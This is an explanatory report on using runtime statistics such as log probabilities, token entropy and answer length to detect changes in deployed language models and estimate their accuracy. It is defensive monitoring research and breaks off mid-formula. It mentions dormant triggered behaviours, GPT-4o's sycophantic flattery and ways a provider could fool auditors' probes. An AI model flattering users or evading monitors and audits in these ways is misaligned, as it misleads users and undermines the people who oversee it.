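# Can low-level runtime statistics warn of dangerous capability shifts in deployed AI models?

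## What can change in a deployed model, and what is cheap to measure

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token requires a pass through the whole model, which also produces other numbers: a probability for every possible next token, the size of the internal vectors, and the time taken in milliseconds. The operator, meaning whoever runs the model for its users, can record these runtime statistics while serving the model, with almost no extra computing and no labels, human review or separate test. Engineers already watch some of them to keep the service fast. It is far less settled whether they can also warn that a deployed model has become able, or inclined, to do something dangerous.

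Runtime statistics are appealing mostly because they cost less than evaluations, which measure what a model can do directly by giving it tasks and grading the results. Evaluations quickly get expensive for agents, which work through many steps with tools. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software-repair tasks, at several hundred dollars, and one pass over its multimodal counterpart at more than $2,200 for the costliest of three frontier models. A team that edits a prompt or swaps the model has to pay again. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives about $9,500 for one run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate twenty machine-learning papers. One run is also rarely enough. On another agent benchmark, success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed consistently across eight.

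*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a cheaper battery, with a median cost of about $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks. A large lab can afford that many times over, but money is only part of the obstacle. The runs can take many hours, and they cover only tasks that someone thought of beforehand. Runtime statistics arrive continuously and come from actual use.

### Capability and behaviour

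A capability is something a system can do when well prompted and equipped, whether or not it usually does it. Behaviour is what the system does by default in ordinary use. Runtime statistics measure only behaviour, because they come from what the model did with the prompts it happened to get. Drawing conclusions about capability from them takes a further inference, and an early dispute about ChatGPT shows how easily that inference goes wrong.

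*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. In the paper's first version, Chen and colleagues reported its most widely shared result, that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become stupider.

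Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100%. They ran the same models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, none of the models was checking for divisors, so the default guess had changed but no skill had been lost. They also argued that we should expect this pattern, because capabilities come mainly from pre-training, which is slow and expensive, while fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) is cheap and frequent and changes behaviour.

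Chen and colleagues then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version correctly classified about 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites, while the June version correctly classified 2% of the primes and nearly all the composites. The March version's 70% is evidence against the claim that it was only guessing. The two findings probably differ because Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, and more than half of such numbers are even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. The March version seems to have had a modest but real ability to find small divisors, which it used when it wrote out its steps. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The same request did not help the June version, which gave one-word answers without writing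 out any steps.

The June version may have stopped using the skill rather than lost it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in slides from October 2023 that slightly different prompts were enough to bring the capability out, and the coding results support them. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs passed the tests, up from 52% for the earlier version, so the model had improved at programming. The study is strong evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but only weak evidence that it lost capability.

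Chen and colleagues also logged a runtime statistic, the length of the answers. On the prime-number questions, GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, a drop any monitor would have caught. On a set of sensitive questions that a model should refuse, its answers shrank from 652 characters to 141. The June version was safer on these questions: it answered 5% of them directly, down from 21%, and a well-known jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals) worked 31% of the time, down from 78%. Length fell sharply both when the model failed at arithmetic and when its refusals improved, so an operator could not have told from length alone which had happened.

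### The ways a deployed system changes

The most obvious change is to the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. An operator may switch to a newer model, or to a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) notes that providers often make such updates without announcing them, so a customer's carefully tuned prompts stop working for no visible reason.

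Fine-tuning changes the weights of a model already in service. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that the company had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Offline evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the model, but some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

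Other changes leave the weights alone. Operators put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before each conversation, and they can rewrite it in minutes. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt edit on 14 May 2025 for its chatbot Grok's statements about "white genocide" in South Africa. Two months later, in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI traced more undesired replies to a few lines of instructions. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people "who are politically correct".

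Three quieter examples come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), about the company's coding agent:

- On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users faced very long waits. Users soon complained that the agent felt less intelligent.
- On 26 March it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive.
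- On 16 April it added a system-prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations later turned up a 3% drop on one test.

Each change affected a different part of traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. Anthropic needed those reports to find the faults. The same was partly true of GPT-4o, so a fair test would compare runtime statistics with evaluations as companies actually run them, which miss some problems.

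Increasing inference time, the amount of computation a model may spend on a task before it must stop, can raise what a system achieves without any training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on hacking tasks and rates each task by how long it would take a skilled person. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of task that the best models solve 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. Strictly speaking, the models already had this capability, since a generous budget is part of equipping a model well, but the distinction makes no practical difference to the targets of the hacking.

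Similarly, a model that could only describe an attack may be able to carry it out once someone gives it a new tool, such as a terminal. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists the tool environment, retrieved documents, refusal policy and users among the things that drift after release. A new group of users can change every statistic an operator records even when the system itself hasn't changed.

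A dormant behaviour is one the model learned in training but shows only when a particular input, such as a phrase or a date, triggers it. This case is awkward because the weights, the prompt and the software are the same on the day the behaviour appears as on the day before.

An operator usually knows when it has changed its own system, because it keeps a deployment log and can compare the weights file with a stored fingerprint. But it doesn't know the consequences of those changes, and it gets no notice of bugs, changes in its users, or triggers. An outside customer doesn't have a log.

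### Following one token

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is". The software splits it into tokens, and for each token it looks up a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a small network transforms the result, and the layer adds its output to the token's vector. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. Its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is called the activation norm.

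Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many parallel networks called experts. For each token, a router assigns every expert a weight and sends the token to the few experts with the highest weights. Routing entropy measures how evenly the router spreads its weight across the experts.

After the last layer the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. Two statistics come straight from these. The log probability of a token is ln p, which is 0 for a certainty and more negative the less likely the token. The token entropy is

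H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If "Paris" has probability 0.97 and three other tokens have 0.01 each, the entropy H is about 0.17. If four tokens have 0.25 each, H is about 1.39. High entropy means that many continuations are plausible. The model may lack the relevant information, or the question may be open, such as what to name a cat.

A sampler then sharpens or flattens the probabilities according to its temperature setting and draws one token. Raising the temperature therefore produces more varied text from an unchanged model. The chosen token is added to the prompt, and the pass repeats until the model emits a stop marker. Meanwhile, the serving software counts tokens, times the response and records how much earlier computation it reused from a cache.

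| Statistic | Where it arises | Operator with the weights | Outside customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | Between layers | Yes | No |
| Routing entropy | Router, in mixture-of-experts models | Yes | No |
| Log probability, token entropy | After the last layer | Yes | Only where the provider returns probabilities, usually for a few top tokens |
| Token count | Serving software | Yes | Yes, though hidden reasoning may appear only as a total |
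| Latency | Serving software | Yes | Yes, mixed with network delay |
| Cache reuse | Serving software | Yes | Sometimes, on the bill |

A company that builds a product on someone else's model counts as a customer in this table, even if it has many users. For this reason, Xie recommends building monitors first on the visible record of prompts, responses and feedback, with internal signals as an optional refinement. Using only model outputs, Dima and colleagues compared five OpenAI models. They had each model write 2,000 fictional reviews, along with news stories and tweets, and compared the distributions of features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. These simple features were enough to distinguish the models. Where a provider returns probabilities, tests on fixed prompts can use those as well.

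### Scoring a detector

A statistic becomes a detector once someone sets a threshold and raises an alarm when a value exceeds it. In a hypothetical example, an operator makes seven updates to a model, records how far a statistic moves from its baseline after each one, and later learns that two were harmful. The statistic moved by 9 and 4 after the harmful updates, and by 7, 3, 2, 2 and 1 after the harmless ones.

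With the threshold at 5, the detector flags the harmful update that scored 9 and the harmless one that scored 7. It has caught one of the two harmful updates and flagged one of the five harmless ones, so its false positive rate (the share of harmless updates it flags) is 20%. At a threshold of 8, the false positive rate falls to zero, but the detector still misses the harmful update that scored 4. At 3.5, it catches both harmful updates, and the false positive rate is 20% again.

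AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful update scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Two harmful and five harmless updates make ten pairs. The harmful update scores higher in nine of them, and in the tenth it scores 4 while the harmless one scores 7, so the AUROC is 0.9.

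An AUROC depends on what the experimenter counted as bad. A detector might separate changed models from unchanged ones perfectly and still score 0.5 at separating harmful changes from harmless ones. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare the bad cases are, although in practice their rarity affects how many alarms are worth acting on.

### Has something changed, what, and is it dangerous?

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) sets three goals for monitoring image classifiers whose input data may shift: detect the shift, characterise it, and give some guidance on whether it is harmful. For any runtime statistic, the corresponding questions are whether something has changed, what has changed (the weights, the prompt, the software or the users), and whether the change is dangerous.

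Detection is the easiest to study, and Rabanser and colleagues focused mostly on it. They also observed that data shifts constantly in practice, often harmlessly. *DriftGuard* (2026), on the moderation of toxic text, likewise warns that a model's inputs or predictions can drift with no loss of performance. Many alerts from a monitor that only detects shifts will therefore be correct but not useful.

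Rabanser and colleagues could not judge harm from the statistic alone. They took the samples most typical of the new data, obtained correct labels for them, and checked the classifier's answers against those labels. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) raise an alarm when a model's average error since deployment exceeds its earlier error by more than a set tolerance. Their method still needs a small set of true labels, which it supplements with machine-made ones. They note that monitors without true labels can limit false alarms only by making hard-to-validate assumptions about the model's calibration (whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right).

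Harm in that literature also differs from the danger this report is about. Zhang and colleagues define a harmful shift as one that raises the error rate. A model that becomes much better at breaking into computers makes fewer errors, so a monitor built on their definition would record an improvement.

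## Detecting a changed model from token probabilities on fixed prompts

The most controlled way to check whether a deployed model has changed is to send it the same prompt repeatedly and compare the results. Because the prompt is fixed, changes in who uses the model or what they ask cannot affect the comparison. Operators can check their own deployment logs, so these tests matter most to customers, researchers and regulators who reach a model through an API (a programming interface to a hosted service) and can otherwise identify it only by its name.

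A model's name does not reliably identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 readings of the configuration label that OpenAI attaches to its responses, for six model names over two months. None of the six names kept a stable configuration, including the dated versions, which customers choose because they are supposed to stay fixed. A safety evaluation applies to the configuration tested, so Ristea and Mavroudis argue that later users need a way to tell whether they are still using that configuration.

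### Why identical requests give different numbers

A prompt's log probabilities differ slightly from one request to the next even when nobody has changed the model, so checking whether they exactly equal saved values can't reliably detect a change.

The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. With three digits of precision, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

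To save money, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Its kernels (the low-level programs that do the arithmetic) split up long sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, which changes the order in which they add the same numbers. A customer's results therefore depend on how busy the server is. Another common explanation is that a graphics chip's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable sequence, but Thinking Machines rejects this because a language model run twice on exactly the same batch gives exactly the same result. Providers may also send successive requests to different hardware, which adds more variation.

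The effect can also change the generated text. Thinking Machines gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

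With kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels were slower: in a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. An operator who accepts the slowdown could check for exact equality, as long as the hardware and software stayed the same. Outside customers cannot replace the kernels, so they have to treat the variation as noise and average over many requests to detect any change smaller than that noise.

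### Logprob tracking, step by step

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this averaging with what must be close to the smallest possible request. Their method, logprob tracking, works as follows:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the leading candidates. Providers that offer these return between 5 and 20.
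2. Repeat the request N times. The benchmark described below used N = 10. Later, collect another N responses.
3. For every token that appears in any response, average its log probability before and after. If a token is missing from one response's list, fill in the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.

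If a₁, …, aₙ are the averages before and b₁, …, bₙ the averages after, the statistic is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose only two tokens appear. Their average log probabilities were −0.50 and −1.20, and are now −0.56 and −1.12. The absolute differences are 0.06 and 0.08, so S = 0.07. The first token's probability fell from about 61% to 57%, and the second's rose from about 30% to 33%.

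Whether 0.07 is large depends on how much the token probabilities from an endpoint (one model as served by one provider) vary even when the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues check this with a permutation test. They pool the responses from before and after, split them at random into two new groups of the same size, compute S for these groups, and repeat this many times. If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and the real S should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one. If 3 shuffles in 1,000 reach 0.07, the p-value is 0.003, meaning that an unchanged endpoint would produce a gap at least this large only about 3 times in 1,000.

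The number of responses limits how strong the evidence can be. There are only 20 ways to assign six responses to two groups of three, and swapping the groups doesn't change S, so the p-value cannot fall below 2 in 20. With ten responses in each group there are 184,756 ways, and the minimum p-value is about 0.00001, which is too low to matter.

The permutation test is valid for noise of any distribution, as long as that distribution is the same both times responses are collected. Server load alone could make ten responses collected on a quiet night differ from ten collected on a busy afternoon.

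A single-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter all of a model's weights. Their effects therefore appear even on prompts unrelated to the purpose of the change. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a model on computer code and could detect the change from how it continued Wikipedia articles. Chauvin and colleagues found that their longest prompt, at 33 tokens, improved the AUROC by only about one percentage point over their shortest.

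### Sensitivity to small, known changes

To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They started with five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), each with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and made 58 variants of each, 290 in total. They fine-tuned some variants on 1 to 512 ordinary chat conversations, pruned others by deleting a fraction of their weights, and added random noise to the weights of the rest. During testing, they mixed their prompts with simulated traffic so that the log probabilities would be realistically noisy.

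They compared logprob tracking with two other methods. The first is a cheaper version of what Chen and colleagues did with ChatGPT: it tests the model on 100 multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra and checks whether its accuracy has changed. The second, Gao and colleagues' model equality testing, compares samples of generated text.

| Method | What it sends | AUROC | Cost per year, sampling hourly |
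|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | One letter, for one token of output | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, for 50 tokens of output each | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap considerably (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so it isn't certain that logprob tracking is more accurate overall than the algebra questions. But logprob tracking is more than 2,000 times cheaper, which makes it the better choice for monitoring hundreds of endpoints.

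The overall scores also average over easy and hard cases, and the methods differ much more on the hard ones. Logprob tracking still reached an AUROC of 0.9 when a variant had lost only about one weight in a thousand. To reach the same AUROC, the algebra questions needed a variant that had lost about one weight in sixteen, and model equality testing needed one that had lost half. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation.

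It did much worse on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The other two methods also did poorly. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to how little LoRA changes the model. In the smallest of the five models, one step of ordinary fine-tuning shifted the weights by a distance of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, while one step of LoRA shifted them by 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, about 3,000 times less. It took 256 steps of LoRA to move the weights as far as one ordinary step. However, both kinds of training used the same very low learning rate, and people usually run LoRA with a much higher one, so the benchmark probably understates how easy a typical LoRA update would be to detect.

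### Four months of live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, sending hourly requests for more than four months. They had no record of when changes happened, so they set their detector to report changes rarely. Every hour they computed S between two adjacent windows of 24 responses, each covering a full day. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

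That rule is very strict, because an S of 1.0 means that log probabilities moved by 1 on average, which multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7. In the worked example, S was 0.07. The field study must therefore have left out many changes as small as those the method could detect on TinyChange.

Even so, it found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, to zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, for which a customer might expect the provider to serve the published weights unchanged. The exceptions included changes to xAI's Grok 4 and to a copy of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service.

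OpenAI's clean record is compatible with the unstable configuration labels that Ristea and Mavroudis found, because a provider can replace servers or software while changing the probabilities too little to reach an alarm threshold of 1.0.

Nobody confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The study therefore gives no false positive rate on live traffic, and its explanations for the changes remain guesses.

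A provider could hide its updates by answering test requests from a stored copy of the old token probabilities, since requests consisting of the letter "x" are easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues think this would create inconsistencies elsewhere and damage the provider's reputation if discovered. Ristea and Mavroudis consider a provider that tunes its new configuration to match the old one on whatever probes an auditor is likely to use. Even unlimited queries would not be enough for the auditor to detect that change.

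Other obstacles are less deliberate. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models. At the prices used in the study, this would raise the cost of hourly monitoring from 14 cents a year to a bit under $2, which is only a minor obstacle. Some changes don't affect the first token at all, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner at busy times.

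### Monitoring with text alone

The bigger restriction is that most providers do not return log probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, 710 responded, and only 164 of those (23%) returned them. For the rest, a monitor has only the text, which contains much less information because it shows which token the model sampled but not how likely each top-ranked token was.

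Model equality testing makes up for this by sampling many completions. Gao and colleagues collect an average of ten completions for each of 25 prompts from the endpoint, and the same from a reference copy of the model. They check whether completions from the same source agree with each other, position by position, more often than completions from different sources. With false alarms held to 5%, the test caught a median of 77.4% of quantized and watermarked copies. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave text that differed detectably from what Meta's published weights produce. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the expense adds up if a customer repeats it every hour.

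*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses fewer tokens by choosing the prompts better. The method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), looks for border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the model's top choice, and samples the model's responses to them at the lowest temperature available.

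Temperature is what makes a near-tie so sensitive. If token i has score zᵢ, then at temperature τ the model picks it with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / (exp(z₁/τ) + exp(z₂/τ) + …)

If two tokens are exactly tied at 50% each and an update raises the score of one by 0.01, its probability at temperature 1 rises to about 50.25%, and it would take tens of thousands of samples to notice. At temperature 0.001, dividing the scores by the temperature turns the gap of 0.01 into a gap of 10, and the favoured token is chosen more than 99.99% of the time. A prompt that used to produce two different answers now almost always produces the same one, so a few samples are enough to reveal the change.

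If one token leads by a wide margin, lowering the temperature instead makes an update harder to detect. The model gives the same token before and after the update, so the samples don't show that the model has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider a very small change to the weights in some direction h, and show that the miss rate of the best possible test is governed by a signal-to-noise ratio:

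SNR² = (1/τ²) · hᵀ Jᵀ Σ(p) J h

Here J holds the derivative of every token's score with respect to every weight, so J h lists how fast each score moves when the weights move in direction h. The matrix Σ(p) = diag(p) − p pᵀ turns that list into a variance. SNR² is therefore the variance of the score movements, weighting each token by its probability, divided by the square of the temperature. Let k be the number of tokens that share the top score. As τ approaches 0:

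- if k = 1, SNR² goes to 0;
- if k ≥ 2, SNR² goes to infinity, unless the scores of the tied tokens all move by the same amount, which practically never happens for a random change.

Chauvin and colleagues call this a phase transition because the ratio of the variance to τ² has no intermediate limit as τ shrinks. With a single leading token, all the probability concentrates on that token, and the ratio falls to zero because the variance shrinks much faster than τ². With two tied tokens, each keeps a probability of one half, so the variance stays at a quarter of the squared difference between their movements and the ratio grows without limit.

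Exact ties between token scores are common in practice, although they should be extremely rare between real numbers. Rounding makes close scores equal, and noise from batching changes the order of closely scored tokens from one request to the next. Logprob tracking has to average out this noise, but B3IT relies on it to find its prompts.

To find border inputs, the monitor sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that give more than one answer. A prompt with two equally likely answers has a 75% chance of showing both in three tries. Chauvin and colleagues needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find border inputs on most of the commercial services they tested. They sample each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference, and later checks take only three samples from each of five prompts.

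Three samples from one prompt are weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases when two answers are equally likely. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. It still scored 0.87 when the only change was one step of fine-tuning. The best version of model equality testing reached 0.61 at a similar cost, and 0.88 at $67 a year. Customers who see only text can therefore detect changes with nearly the sensitivity of logprob tracking.

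Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 live endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. The method fails when a provider hides a model's reasoning, because the first token the model writes is then hidden too. This happened with two OpenAI open-weight models on Amazon Bedrock. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to work on a different model, so a monitor may have to search again after every change.

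In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or roughly 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the logprob study, but it isn't evidence that providers have become less stable, because the endpoints were different and the alarm rule was more lenient. One of the eight changes has a documented cause. On 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 and noted it in its public changelog. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model and received answers from the new one.

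### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

These results are very good for detecting whether something has changed. Monitoring can also provide some assurance when S stays within its normal range after a safety evaluation. In that case, the provider has probably not swapped the model or retrained all its weights, and the evaluation probably still applies. The assurance is weaker for a light LoRA update, and it doesn't cover changes that the probe doesn't reach, such as new instructions in a consumer app.

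An alarm is harder to use, because new kernels, a different graphics chip and a harmful fine-tune can all trigger it. Chauvin and colleagues did not try to separate model updates from infrastructure changes. In their view, any systematic change can spoil research or break a product, so providers should disclose all of them. That is reasonable for reproducibility, but someone worried about dangerous capabilities needs to know which kind of change occurred. Higher sensitivity makes this problem worse, since one training step on an ordinary conversation is enough to trigger the test and almost certainly doesn't change what the model can do.

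The evidence suggests that the size of a shift does not reliably separate dangerous changes from harmless ones. On one endpoint in the logprob study, the names of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attributed this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, yet it was large enough to pass their strict threshold. A short LoRA run on harmful examples, by contrast, might produce a very small shift. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.392) between the distance separating pairs of endpoints and the difference in their scores on a programming test. One of the largest distances was between two versions of a Llama model that both failed nearly every task, one by writing incorrect code and the other by writing gibberish.

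The monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Each check sends 800 short requests using a fixed set of ordinary prompts. In controlled trials, the researchers switched a model for one from another family, upgraded it to a newer version, quantized it and replaced the software running it. Each change raised one alarm at the next hourly check. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 also raised one alarm, after 18 checks.

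They then monitored several companies serving the same open-weight model, Kimi K2. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, never triggered an alarm in November 2025, while the one run by DeepInfra triggered an alarm at nearly every check. When a service changes that often, its past behavior is a poor baseline, so *KBF* (2026), which audits relays that pass requests on to other companies' models, leaves history-based monitors out of its comparison.

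In December the monitor flagged a change at another provider, Parasail. Parasail's staff confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had moved the model to a different hardware supplier.

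## Estimating accuracy from token entropy on live traffic

Fixed-prompt tests can show that a model has changed, but not how well it handles the work its users send. An operator normally has to grade answers to measure that. Using token entropy might take less work, because it is available for every token of every real answer and tends to be higher in wrong answers than in right ones. If that link is strong enough, an operator could estimate accuracy on live traffic without grading it.

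Token entropy is higher the more evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so H is 0.80 even if the token with probability 0.7 is wrong. An operator therefore has to learn how entropy relates to accuracy from graded examples, then assume that the relationship still holds for ungraded traffic.

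Most methods of this kind make that assumption. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that they usually allow the mix of inputs to change but require the relation between an input and its outcome to stay fixed. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), confidence no longer reliably tracks accuracy when the data shift in other ways.

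### Entropy Sentinel

The most thorough test of the idea on language models comes from Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*. Their method has four steps:

1. At each token of an answer, compute the entropy from the 20 most probable candidates, the most that commercial APIs return. Using the full vocabulary instead made almost no difference.
2. Summarise the resulting series in 17 numbers. Ten describe how the entropies are distributed: their mean, standard deviation, maximum, five percentiles and two measures of shape. One is their sum. The other six come from the probabilities of the tokens the model actually chose, although three of those six only restate others on a different scale.
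3. Train a small predictor on graded answers to turn these numbers into a probability that the answer is correct. The main version is a random forest, which averages the votes of many simple decision trees.
4. Average the predictions over a slice of traffic, such as all the coding requests. The average is the estimated accuracy for that slice.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro first tried this on ten sets of maths and science questions with nine open-weight models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. Using just the ten distribution features, they trained each model's predictor on only two sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OlympiadBench (competition problems), then estimated accuracy on the other eight. The average error ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B.

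These estimates were good even where the predictor could barely tell a right answer from a wrong one, because errors on individual answers go in both directions and largely cancel when averaged over a slice. This makes the method better suited to finding weak areas than to flagging single answers. Averaging doesn't remove errors that push all the predictions the same way, so the method is still vulnerable to those.

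A simpler predictor can also work. An older method picks a single threshold on one feature and counts every answer on the confident side as correct. With maximum entropy as the feature, its median error across all the training sets was 8 points, compared with 13 for the random forest. But this method needs right-or-wrong labels, which open-ended conversation doesn't have.

To test the predictor on conversation, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used about 1,300 turns of real user requests in 11 categories. Another language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, scored each answer from 1 to 10. They trained the predictor on ten categories, used it to estimate the average score for the eleventh, and repeated this for every category. The table gives the correlation r between estimated and actual results in both experiments.

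| Model | r, maths and science accuracy | r, judge's scores on conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.98 | −0.22 |

On conversation, the link held for only the first four models. For the other five, the data are compatible with no relationship. Each correlation rests on 11 points, so even the strongest, for Phi-3.5-mini, is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.98. A tendency for longer answers to score better doesn't fully explain that model's result, since length alone gave a correlation of 0.13.

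Good results on maths didn't predict good results on conversation. Ministral 3 3B has one of the best correlations on maths and the worst on conversation. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro could not explain why token entropy correlates with accuracy in some models but not others, so an operator has to check each model on its own traffic.

The direction of the link between entropy and accuracy may also depend on the task. On the maths and science questions, wrong answers usually had higher entropy. In conversation, the correlations for individual features suggest that, for the four models that worked, the judge gave better scores to categories with higher average entropy. Creative writing might explain this, since a good story has many plausible next words. The signs of the published correlations are not fully consistent, so this is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat high entropy as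 a general mark of poor work.

### Instability within one answer

An average over a whole answer can hide the point at which the reasoning goes wrong. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, look for that point by adding two quantities at each token t:

Iₜ = Dₜ + Hₜ

Hₜ is the token entropy. Dₜ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved since the previous step. If the old probabilities are pᵢ, the new ones are qᵢ, and mᵢ is the average of the two, then

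D = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

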